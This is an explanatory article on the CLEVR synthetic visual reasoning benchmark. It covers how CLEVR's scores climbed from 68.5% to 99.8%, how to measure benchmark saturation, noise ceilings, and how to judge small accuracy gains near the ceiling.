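# Saturated Synthetic Visual Reasoning Benchmarks: Reading Scores Near 98% and Measuring Progress Beyond Them

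## CLEVR-style benchmarks and how their scores reached the ceiling

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In a synthetic benchmark, a computer program generates the images, questions and answers. The most widely used synthetic benchmark for visual reasoning is CLEVR, which a group at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research released in December 2016. Its images show a few plain solids, and its questions are similar to "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" A model receives an image and a question and must return one of 28 possible answers, such as a colour, a number or "yes".

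In 2016, the best model that CLEVR's creators tested answered 68.5% of the questions correctly. Less than two years later, a model answered 99.8% correctly, leaving later models only 0.2 percentage points to gain. These scores drew attention because CLEVR had become "the standard benchmark to test visual reasoning models", according to *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (2019).

### Why researchers generate tests by program

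CLEVR tests visual question answering, in which a model is given a picture and a question in English and must produce the answer. Many earlier benchmarks paired photographs with questions that people had written, and a model can answer some of these without using the image. For example, people mostly ask what covers the ground when a photograph shows snow, so a model that always answers "snow" does well on that question. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse famous in the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic until careful observers found that he was reacting to cues from the people around him.

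Photographs also make it hard to tell why a model failed. A model that gets a question about a street scene wrong may have missed an object, found all the objects but reasoned badly about them, or lacked some everyday knowledge, and the score is the same in each case.

In CLEVR-style benchmarks, a program draws each scene and writes the questions about it. The program has a complete list of the objects, so it can compute each answer exactly, without relying on an annotator's judgement. It also controls how often each answer comes up, so a model gains little by guessing from the wording. It records the operations each question requires, which lets researchers separate a model's counting errors from, say, its errors about colour. The image contains everything relevant to the question, so outside knowledge doesn't help.

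Synthetic benchmarks for visual reasoning existed before CLEVR appeared in 2016, but they were small. SHAPES, which used coloured shapes on a grid, had 15,616 questions, but only 244 were distinct, compared with 853,554 in CLEVR.

### Building a scene and a question

The CLEVR generator first creates a scene with three to ten randomly chosen objects. Each object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. Specifying one kind takes less than seven bits of information (log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6). *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) cites this figure when it discusses how well success on CLEVR transfers to real-world tasks.

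The generator stores the objects in a scene graph, a data structure whose nodes are the objects and whose links are spatial relations such as "left of". The 3D software Blender then renders the graph as an image, with small random shifts of the camera and the lights. No two objects may intersect, every object must be at least partly visible, and each pair needs a small margin between centres, so that "left of" is rarely a close call. "Behind" has a purely geometric meaning: project the camera's line of sight onto the ground, and the object further along that line is behind the other one. (Ordinary prepositions depend on viewpoint and context in ways that the authors found hard to reproduce, so they settled for a simple rule.)

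The questions come from 90 question families. Each family has one template for a functional program and, on average, four English templates that express it. A functional program is the sequence of elementary operations, such as filter, relate, count and compare, that defines a question and computes its answer. For example, one family has an English template with slots for a colour and a material. Filling the first slot with "red" and leaving the second empty produces "How many red things are there?" and a program that takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. Some templates have as many as 19 slots, and the generator also swaps in synonyms, so 90 families can produce hundreds of thousands of distinct questions.

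Most ways of filling the slots give bad questions, though. Take "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" If several cubes stand to the right of the sphere, the question has no single answer, and the authors call it ill-posed. If the scene contains only one cube, the sphere is superfluous. The question then looks like two steps of reasoning and needs only one, and the authors call it degenerate. The generator rejects both kinds. Trying every combination of slot values would take far too long, so it fills the slots one after another, checks each choice against the scene graph, and gives up on a line of choices as soon as it is bound to fail. (If the scene has no sphere, there is no point in working out what is to the right of one.)

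In the last step, the generator discards surplus questions within each family so that the possible answers come up about equally often. Johnson and colleagues checked the result with models that never see the image. The balancing worked well for questions about a single attribute, where these models did no better than guessing. They got about 50% right on size (two options), 12.5% on colour (eight), 50% on material (two) and 33.3% on shape (three).

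The generator could only push the answers to counting questions towards an even spread, because a scene with five objects cannot have the answer "nine". A model given only the question text got 42% of the counting questions right. The same model got about 60% on yes-or-no questions about whether something exists. The paper's tentative explanation is that longer descriptions more often lead to a "no", since a scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube.

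The benchmark has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions. The training set has 70,000 images and 699,989 questions. The validation set, which developers use to tune their models, has 15,000 images and 149,991 questions, and the test set has 15,000 images and 149,988 questions. About 17,000 of the test questions also appear in the training set, but with different images.

### One question, from program to answer

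The supplement to the CLEVR paper works through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with three objects: a small brown cube, a grey cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The program, with the innermost operation running first, is

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

It runs as follows:

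1. `scene` returns all three objects.
2. `filter_shape(cylinder)` keeps the grey cylinder.
3. `unique` confirms that exactly one object is left. With two cylinders in the scene, it would flag the question as ill-posed here.
4. `relate(behind)` returns everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. `filter_shape(cube)` keeps the cubes in that set. There is nothing to remove.
6. `unique` confirms again that one object is left.
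7. `query_color` returns "brown".

This question has a shortcut. Both cubes are brown, so a model that ignored the cylinder and reported the colour of any cube would also be right. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that still gives the same answer the effective question, which here is "What color is the cube?" On questions about attributes, the models' accuracy had no visible connection with the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question got longer. So a question with many steps isn't necessarily hard, and the benchmark counts a correct answer in full however the model reached it.

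### Accuracy, error rate and the human baseline

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. On the CLEVR test set, one percentage point of accuracy is about 1,500 questions.

Human accuracy on CLEVR was measured on 5,500 random questions from the test set. Three workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered each question, and their majority vote was correct 92.6% of the time. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) lists the human scores by question type. People scored 95.0% on naming an attribute of an object and 86.7% on counting, but only 79.0% on judging whether two groups contain the same number of objects.

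An attentive adult can do all of this. Most of the errors are presumably slips or involve objects that are mostly hidden behind others. The human baseline therefore measures how accurately paid workers do a tedious job, not the highest accuracy possible. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) called an accuracy of 95.5% "super-human" in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. That accuracy was above the human baseline, but the word suggests more than the comparison supports.

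### From 41.8% to 99.8%

The simplest method tried on CLEVR, the question-type baseline, ignores the image and gives the most frequent training answer for each type of question. It scores 41.8%. The strongest model in the original paper, stacked attention, scored 68.5%. It divides the image into a grid, weights the cells by their estimated relevance to the question over one or more rounds, and predicts the answer from the weighted result. On questions that compare an attribute of two objects, it did barely better than random guessing.

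Even that starting score varied between implementations. In 2017 Johnson and colleagues retrained stacked attention and got 69.8%, or 73.2% with a larger final classifier, while Santoro and colleagues tuned their own version and got 76.6%. Including the starting score, results for more or less the same architecture span eight points.

Much of the later progress came from models that mirror the structure of the questions. A module network is a set of small neural networks, each meant for one operation, such as finding or counting objects. For each question, the system predicts which modules to connect and in what order, then runs the assembled network on the image. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) reached 83.7% this way in *Learning to Reason*, after first training their system to imitate layouts they derived from CLEVR's own functional programs. Training a model on the functional programs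 as well as on the answers is called program supervision. Without it, the same system scored 69.0%, about level with stacked attention.

In the model from the 2017 paper by Johnson and colleagues, a program generator translates the English question into a functional program. An execution engine then assembles small networks, one for each function in the program, and runs the combined network on the image. The model scored 96.9% with all of the roughly 700,000 training programs, 95.4% with 18,000, and 88.6% with 9,000.

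Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, kept that program generator and redesigned the modules. In their model, TbD, the modules that search the image pass on only an attention map of the currently selected regions, so a researcher can inspect each step. The maps showed stray attention on the background and trouble with objects close together. After two changes to address these problems, the score rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

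*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) goes furthest in this direction. Its model, NS-VQA, uses one network to turn the image into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and coordinates, and another to turn the question into a program. Ordinary Python code, with no learned parts, then runs the program on the table. NS-VQA reached 99.8% with 270 annotated programs, three for each question family, though it also needed 4,000 images with full descriptions of their objects. With one program per family, it scored 74.4%.

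Other groups left the functional programs out altogether and trained on images, questions and answers. The Relation Network of Santoro and colleagues has pairwise comparison built in. It treats the cells of an image grid as "objects" *o*, applies one small network *g* to every pair of them together with the question *q*, adds up the results, and passes the sum to a second network *f* that picks the answer:

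$$a = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

The relation network, which compares pairs of objects, scored 95.5% on CLEVR. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) has no such comparison step. It combines a fairly ordinary image network with a second network that processes the question and outputs two numbers, γ and β, for each visual feature *F*. The image network then replaces *F* with γ*F* + β, so the question can turn features up, down or off. FiLM scored 97.7%.

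*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, a chain of twelve identical cells. Each cell selects some words of the question, uses them to look up part of the image, and adds what it retrieves to a running memory, which the model uses to produce its final answer. MAC scored 98.9% on CLEVR. In the same month, *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) reported 96.8% for a different design, although CLEVR does not particularly require a working memory.

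General-purpose models came later. In *MDETR*, Kamath, Singh and colleagues (2021) present an object detector that takes text as well as an image and draws boxes around the things the text mentions. It has no component designed specifically for multi-step reasoning. CLEVR doesn't supply boxes, so the researchers rebuilt the scenes in Blender from the scene graphs and computed the boxes from them. MDETR scored 99.7% on CLEVR.

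| Model | Year | Training signal besides images and questions | Accuracy (%) | Error rate (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-type baseline | 2016 | answers | 41.8 | 58.2 | CLEVR paper, as reprinted by Santoro and colleagues |
| Stacked attention | 2016 | answers | 68.5 | 31.5 | CLEVR paper, as reprinted by Santoro and colleagues |
| *People, majority of three* | 2016 | none | 92.6 | 7.4 | CLEVR paper, as reprinted by Santoro and colleagues |
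| Module networks, end-to-end | 2017 | answers, layouts from programs | 83.7 | 16.3 | Hu and colleagues |
| Program generator with execution engine | 2017 | answers, 700,000 programs | 96.9 | 3.1 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Relation Networks | 2017 | answers | 95.5 | 4.5 | Santoro and colleagues |
| FiLM | 2017 | answers | 97.7 | 2.3 | Perez and colleagues |
| MAC | 2018 | answers | 98.9 | 1.1 | Hudson and Manning |
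| TbD | 2018 | answers, all programs | 99.1 | 0.9 | Mascharka and colleagues |
| NS-VQA | 2018 | answers, 270 programs, 4,000 annotated scenes | 99.8 | 0.2 | Yi and colleagues |
| MDETR | 2021 | answers, object boxes | 99.7 | 0.3 | Kamath and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, even apart from the training signal. Yi and colleagues say they evaluated on the validation set, while most of the other scores come from the test set. The choice of set can matter when scores are this high. The Relation Network, for example, scored 96.8% on validation questions and 95.5% on test questions.

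Scores are also worth checking against each model's own paper. The comparison table in Mascharka and colleagues lists 88.8% for the end-to-end module network, but Hu and colleagues, who introduced the network, report 83.7%. The same row also lists 88.8% under attribute comparison, so the first figure looks like a copying error.

### An exam that is too easy

Suppose a teacher gives a final-year mathematics class an exam of a hundred sums like 7 + 8. Nearly everyone scores between 97 and 100. One student may be far better at mathematics than another, but the marks can't show it, because nobody can score more than 100 and the difference between a 98 and a 99 is one careless slip. The same exam would work well for a class of six-year-olds.

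A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and researchers can no longer reliably tell them apart by their scores. Statisticians call this loss of information a ceiling effect. Making "near" and "reliably" precise takes a formal test, but CLEVR's scores show the general pattern. In 2017, module networks and FiLM scored 14 points apart. MAC, TbD, NS-VQA and MDETR work in very different ways, yet their scores all fall within one point of each other. *NeSyCoCo* (December 2024) reported 99.7% for a new model, which is no higher than the scores from 2018 and 2021.

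Small accuracy gains near the ceiling can look impressive when reported as relative reductions in error. Perez and colleagues wrote that FiLM roughly halved the error of the best earlier model without program supervision, from 4.5% to 2.3%, and Hudson and Manning wrote that MAC more than halved FiLM's error. Both claims are arithmetically correct, but the first halving added 2.2 percentage points of accuracy and the second about 1.2. Halving the error of a model at 99.6% accuracy would add only 0.2 points, or about 300 questions.

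The questions that models still get wrong are also unrepresentative of what CLEVR was meant to measure. Hudson and Manning found that most of MAC's errors were either counts that were off by one or cases where one object largely hid another. Kamath and colleagues consider the visual side of CLEVR "not really challenging by modern standards", except for heavily hidden objects and near-ties in position, such as two objects almost equally close to the camera. They think the real difficulty is in the language, since a question can involve up to 20 reasoning steps. If so, a model that has mastered the long questions gains its last few tenths of a point largely by recognizing half-hidden objects, which is a useful skill but a different one from multi-step reasoning.

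The makers of CLEVR did not intend the score as a target. In the original paper Johnson and colleagues stressed that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself". They pointed out that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well and still fail in real settings, and they asked researchers to use the benchmark alongside others. (They also built a variant with unfamiliar colour combinations, CoGenT, and the 2017 follow-up added human-written questions, CLEVR-Humans; models with near-perfect CLEVR scores do much worse on both.)

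NS-VQA is fairly close to a system hand-built for CLEVR, although it learns to parse images and questions. Its object detector has 48 categories, one for each combination of CLEVR's shapes, materials and colours, and its Python code has a hand-written module for each operation in CLEVR's programs. MDETR has no hand-written reasoning, and its score is only 0.1 percentage points lower.

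## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated

Researchers define a saturated benchmark in at least three ways. Some require models to match human accuracy, some require the best score to pass a fixed mark such as 95%, and some require the top models to be statistically indistinguishable. CLEVR met the first two definitions in 2017, and MAC, TbD, NS-VQA and MDETR all score within about a point of 100% on it. Under the third definition, CLEVR's five best scores can indicate anything from "very low" to "very high" saturation, depending on one setting in the formula.

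### Human level, a fixed score or a statistical tie

A benchmark can still distinguish between models after they surpass human accuracy. On CLEVR, the error rate fell from 4.5% for the Relation Network to 0.2% for NS-VQA, and both models were more accurate than the human baseline of 92.6%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reject human accuracy as a criterion for saturation partly for this reason. They add that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. Human accuracy is still a sensible mark to watch if the aim is to hand a job over from people to a model, and readers who have never heard of CLEVR can understand it.

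A fixed threshold is easier to apply because it needs only one model's score, and a benchmark's makers can announce it in advance. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes how this works in practice for language models. The best models score below 50% on a new benchmark at first. Scores then rise and level off, often around 90–95%, and developers attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on. For example, some developers stopped reporting results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, once leading models reached about 95%.

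A score of 95% means different things on different tests. If a tenth of a test's recorded answers are wrong, 90% may be the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. On CLEVR, where a program computes the answers, a model at 95% still gets about 7,500 test questions wrong. A 95% rule would have retired CLEVR before FiLM, MAC or NS-VQA appeared.

The statistical criterion is closest to a benchmark's purpose of comparing models. If the scores no longer rank the top models reliably, they can't help anyone choose between them, regardless of how well people do on the same questions. But the verdict depends on which models are on the leaderboard and how one estimates the noise. A benchmark could also meet this criterion with its top models tied at 40%, which few people would call saturation.

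### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the models are tied but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. A stagnant benchmark can recover, because a new kind of model may break the tie. They admit that the two states are often hard to tell apart in practice, since reliable estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare.

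To measure saturation, they take the best score $s_1$ and the *k*-th best score $s_k$, normally with *k* = 5. (With fewer models the result is unstable, and with more it starts to include outdated ones.) They then estimate the standard error, the typical size of the chance error that comes from using a finite sample of questions. For a difference between two scores it is

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

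where *n* is the number of test questions. In the textbook formula α is 1, so every question counts. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would have tiny standard errors and hardly ever look saturated. The index itself is

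$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_k}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

*R* is the spread of the top scores in units of chance error. When the scores are identical, *R* is 0 and the index *S* is 1. *S* falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. On the paper's scale, *S* is very low below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that. The paper separately counts models as statistically alike when *R* is at most 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

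On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scores 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The effective sample size is about 22, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The one-point gap between these models is only 0.3 standard errors, so the saturation index is 0.92, which is rated "very high".

In this formula, Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition and the second condition never rules out a benchmark. LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, a case Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. A high index therefore shows that the top models are tied, and anyone using it has to check separately how far those models are from the ceiling.

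### Saturation across 60 text benchmarks

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks and kept those with public documentation, clear scoring, usable leaderboards and repeated use. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and method of construction.

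Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The count depends heavily on the settings. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18% of the benchmarks with the same label, and changing it to 0 left only 23%. The order from most to least saturated changed much less (the rank correlations were 0.92 and 0.88, where 1 means an identical order). So the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

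A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the authors analysed all the properties together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that is not statistically significant by itself. The authors suspect that years of tuning models against a fixed target bring their scores closer together, though they say their data can't establish the cause. Citation counts had no significant association with saturation once they controlled for age.

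Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because a larger *n* shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. This pattern is therefore weak evidence that making a test bigger keeps it useful for longer.

Several popular safeguards made no detectable difference:

- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones.
- **Answer format.** The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options did about as well as the 31 that ask for free text.
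- **Templates.** The 14 benchmarks that build questions from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10).

Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but mostly because they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation indices so far, but most were too new to support a conclusion.

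The result on private test sets needs the most caution, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a study with so few cases can miss even a large effect. CLEVR is one more case that supports the result, since its scores reached the ceiling within two years even though its test answers were probably withheld. Kamath and colleagues thank Justin Johnson, the first author of the CLEVR paper, for running MDETR's test-set evaluation, which suggests that outside researchers didn't have the answers.

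The study also excludes all benchmarks that use images. Its findings about age, format and templates may apply to visual reasoning, but nobody has checked this on a comparable sample.

### Applying the index to CLEVR

The formula itself works for any test scored by accuracy. Take NS-VQA (99.8%), MDETR (99.7%), OCCAM (99.4%), TbD (99.1%) and MAC (98.94%). OCCAM, which *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space* (2020) introduced, is a variant of MAC that attends to detected objects instead of the cells of an image grid. (The comparison is slightly untidy, because the researchers measured OCCAM and NS-VQA on the validation set.)

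The spread from first to fifth is 0.86 points. With α = 0.5, the 149,988 test questions count as 387, so

$$SE_\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.998 \times 0.002 + 0.9894 \times 0.0106}{387}} \approx 0.0057, \qquad R \approx \frac{0.0086}{0.0057} \approx 1.5, \qquad S \approx 0.10$$

An index of 0.10 counts as "low" saturation. The table sets this beside the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through as examples.

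| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Spread of top five (points) | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | regularly renewed questions | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | very high |
| Math-500 | competition mathematics | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common false beliefs | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | moderate |
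| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 | low |
| CLEVR | generated questions about generated scenes | 149,988 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 0.10 | low |

CLEVR has the narrowest spread in the table but also the lowest index. That index would make it less saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five models are more than eleven points apart, so it misrepresents how useful the two tests are for comparing new models.

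Most of the distortion comes from CLEVR's size. If Math-500 kept its current scores but had as many questions as CLEVR, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.22. Taking the square root reduces the effect of size but doesn't remove it.

The label also conflicts with the paper's threshold for treating top models as statistically alike, which is an *R* below 1.96. CLEVR's *R* of 1.5 meets that threshold, yet its saturation is labeled low. The same is true of Humanity's Last Exam. The index is only 0.02 at *R* = 1.96, and the label "high" requires *R* to be below about 0.6. Between those values, a benchmark's top models count as tied, but its saturation isn't labeled high.

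Changing α moves CLEVR across the whole scale:

| α | Questions count as | Standard error (points) | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11.2 | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 387 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0.10 | low |
| 1 | 149,988 | 0.03 | 30 | almost 0 | very low |

It helps to turn the calculation around. NS-VQA and MAC are statistically alike only if CLEVR's test questions are worth fewer than about 650 independent ones. They are certainly worth less than their full number, since there are about ten questions for every image and a model that misses an object may get several of them wrong. But even if each of the 15,000 test images counted as a single question, *R* would be above 9. As far as the sampling of questions goes, MAC really is behind NS-VQA. (Retraining a model also changes its score, and this formula leaves that out.)

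A program can always write more questions, so the standard error on any generated test can be made as small as anyone likes. With enough questions, any two models whose accuracy differs at all become statistically separable. The test would then not count as saturated under a purely statistical criterion until the scores were practically identical. More questions of the same kind measure a gap of 0.86 points more precisely without making it larger or more important.

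The choice of models also affects the index. *VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018) describes UnCoRd, a system that scored between 99.7% and 99.8% on CLEVR without learning from any question-answer pairs. Adding it pushes MAC out of the top five and raises the index to 0.18. Adding NeSyCoCo's 99.7% from 2024 as well pushes out TbD and raises the index to 0.46, which is classed as "moderate". None of these scores is new or obscure, so the index for CLEVR depends a good deal on who compiled the list of models.

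For a test this large, it makes more sense to look at how far the best models are from the ceiling and what they still get wrong.

### Locating the real ceiling

A benchmark's noise ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice, and wrong labels and unanswerable questions often put it below 100%. A model scoring 95% has almost nothing left to gain if the ceiling is 96%. If the ceiling is 100%, the model still gets one question in twenty wrong because of its own limitations, not flaws in the test.

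A benchmark's ceiling is at least as high as the best score any model has reached. For CLEVR that score is 99.8%, so the best models are at most 0.2 points from the ceiling. This settles the second of Akhtar and colleagues' conditions without any index. The best score may be higher still. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) reports that a retrained NS-VQA reached 100% on the validation set, after rounding. A score like that leaves almost no room for wrong answers in CLEVR's key. It is also evidence that every answer can be read off the image, but only if the model worked from the images and not from the generator's own list of objects.

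A human average is much weaker evidence of the highest achievable score. It would be an upper limit only if people's mistakes were caused by flaws in the questions. On CLEVR, most of them probably weren't, since models beat the human baseline by seven points.

Wrong labels and badly posed questions lower a benchmark's ceiling, and a label audit is the way to find them. Vendrow and colleagues audited samples from 15 benchmarks that many researchers consider saturated. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the recorded answer if that was the only error, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked information or allowed several answers. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

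VQA v2.0, the only visual benchmark in the audit, pairs photographs with questions written by people. It had the largest share of questions removed, at 352 of the 600 sampled. One of these asks whether a baby has socks on, which can't be determined from the photograph. The audit removed no questions from two of the three logic tests. The paper's introduction puts the share of faulty GSM8K questions at 5%, but its table lists 26 of 300 as removed, or nearly 9%. All these counts are minimums because the method misses a faulty question whenever every model agrees with the answer key.

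A model can score higher than the share of sound questions in a benchmark, so subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% doesn't give the ceiling. On GSM8K, VQA v2.0 and two other tests, Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions outnumbered the leading models' errors. The models must have matched the answer key on some of the faulty questions, perhaps because they made the same assumption as the question's writer or had seen the answer in training.

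Some answer keys are too strict. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation for dropping SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions, so scores levelled off below what the models could do.

CLEVR's generator avoids most of these problems by design, but it allows objects to be partly hidden. When only a sliver of an object is visible, its shape or material may be impossible to tell. Questions that depend on such details probably determine the highest achievable score on CLEVR, and the scores imply that there are very few of them.

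Human-written questions about the same images have a lower ceiling. On CLEVR-Humans, MAC gets 18.5% of the questions wrong after extra training on such questions. Hudson and Manning attributed a fifth of these errors to faulty or ambiguous questions, such as ones that call a cyan object blue. That is 3.7% of all the questions, which suggests a ceiling of about 96%. This estimate is uncertain because MAC may have given the expected answer to other faulty questions by luck.

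### What MAC still gets wrong

Auditing a model's errors can also show what the last few points measure. Hudson and Manning audited MAC's errors on CLEVR itself and found that most were off-by-one counts or involved heavily hidden objects. The miscounts often come on questions that ask for the total of two groups. MAC also tends to count slightly too few when some objects are heavily hidden. They suggest that it may be doing a kind of "continuous" counting, as if a half-visible cylinder added less than one to the total.

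MAC gets 2.9% of counting questions wrong, 0.9% of number comparisons, and 0.5% of each of the other types. Its overall error rate is 1.06%, so counting must account for more than half of its mistakes.

Some evidence indicates that the last points mostly measure vision rather than reasoning. OCCAM's accuracy rose from 97.9% to 99.4% when only its method of extracting image features changed and its reasoning part stayed the same. That gain is equal to most of the gap between FiLM and the best models. According to the UnCoRd paper, more accurate object coordinates would probably remove some of that model's few remaining errors. NS-VQA answers questions by running ordinary code on a table of objects, which rules out faulty execution of the reasoning steps, so its last 0.2% of errors must come from misreading the image or the question.

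Other evidence suggests that some of the remaining errors come from reasoning. With the image features fixed, OCCAM scored 98.6% with eight reasoning steps and 99.4% with twelve. Hudson and Manning raised MAC's validation score from 98.94% to 99.48% by changing how it stores intermediate results, without changing how it processes images. Adding up two groups is also at least partly a reasoning task, even if a hidden object causes the error.

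Scores between about 98% and 99.5% probably reflect both reasoning and perception, while differences above 99.5% probably reflect mainly perception. A model that goes from 98.9% to 99.8% may have learned to count properly, to recognize half-hidden cylinders, or both. The overall score doesn't show which, but accuracy by question type can help. For example, NS-VQA scores 99.7% on counting, so it has nearly eliminated MAC's main weakness.

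### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral, though people usually treat it as a defect. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, top models that bunch at its ceiling may have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch for another reason, such as a test too small or too shallow to reveal real differences between the models.

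A high score shows mastery only if the test measures the ability in question. In 2018, models mastered answering CLEVR's generated questions about its generated scenes, which was real progress from 68.5% accuracy two years earlier. But a high CLEVR score can't establish mastery of visual reasoning in general without evidence from other tests. Before any extra training, MAC answered only 57.4% of the human-written questions about CLEVR's images correctly.

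Vendrow and colleagues would add a stricter requirement, because they think developers drop benchmarks too early, when models are good but not yet dependable. On most of their 15 cleaned benchmarks, none of the leading models of January 2025 scored 100%. Some of the remaining errors formed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Researchers who had attributed the last 5% to bad labels would have missed this pattern.

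The roughly 300 CLEVR validation questions that NS-VQA got wrong are still worth reading for anyone who needs a system to be right every time. Very few of these errors can be due to mistakes in the answer key, unlike errors on GSM8K or VQA v2.0.

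## Judging whether a small gain near the ceiling is real

CLEVR's test set is so large that a gain of 0.2 points is unlikely to result from the choice of test questions, but it could still result from random variation between training runs. When Perez and colleagues trained FiLM five times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, twice the gap between MAC (98.9%) and TbD (99.1%). The larger gains, from the Relation Network to FiLM and from FiLM to MAC, are much more likely to be real.

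### Points, errors removed and log-odds

The claims that FiLM and MAC each halved the error rate measure gains by the share of errors removed, which is the drop in the error rate divided by the old error rate. One can also express the same gains in percentage points or in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, or ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an accuracy of *p*, and have no upper limit.

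Each gain in this table is measured from the row above:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gain in points | Errors removed | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | 95.5 | | | 3.06 | |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 2.20 | 49% | 3.75 | 0.69 |
| MAC | 98.94 | 1.24 | 54% | 4.54 | 0.79 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 0.86 | 81% | 6.21 | 1.68 |

The gains shrink from row to row in percentage points but grow on the other two scales. In log-odds, FiLM's gain is as large as a jump from 50% to 67%. Log-odds also magnify rounding. A reported 99.8% could be anything from 99.75% to 99.85%, and that range is 0.5 in log-odds, most of FiLM's gain.

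The choice of scale can change the size of a finding without changing its direction. In one comparison in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The share of the benchmark gain that did not carry over to real data was 78.5% when measured in percentage points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in the fraction of errors removed.

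Whether a model has halved the error also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. The abstract of the FiLM paper says the model halves the state-of-the-art error on CLEVR, but the comparison leaves out models trained on functional programs. The best of those had already scored 96.9%, and FiLM made only 26% fewer errors than it did. Hudson and Manning compared MAC with the best earlier model of any kind they listed. Their appendix gives MAC's 98.94% as a validation score, though. FiLM's best validation score was 97.84%, so MAC still halved the error, with a 51% reduction.

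### When halving the error rate matters

Error rates matter most when a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. Over 20 steps, raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing the task from 67% to 82%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task the model can finish with a given probability *s*:

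$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If every step of a task must be correct, a model with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps, and one with 99% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 69. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate.

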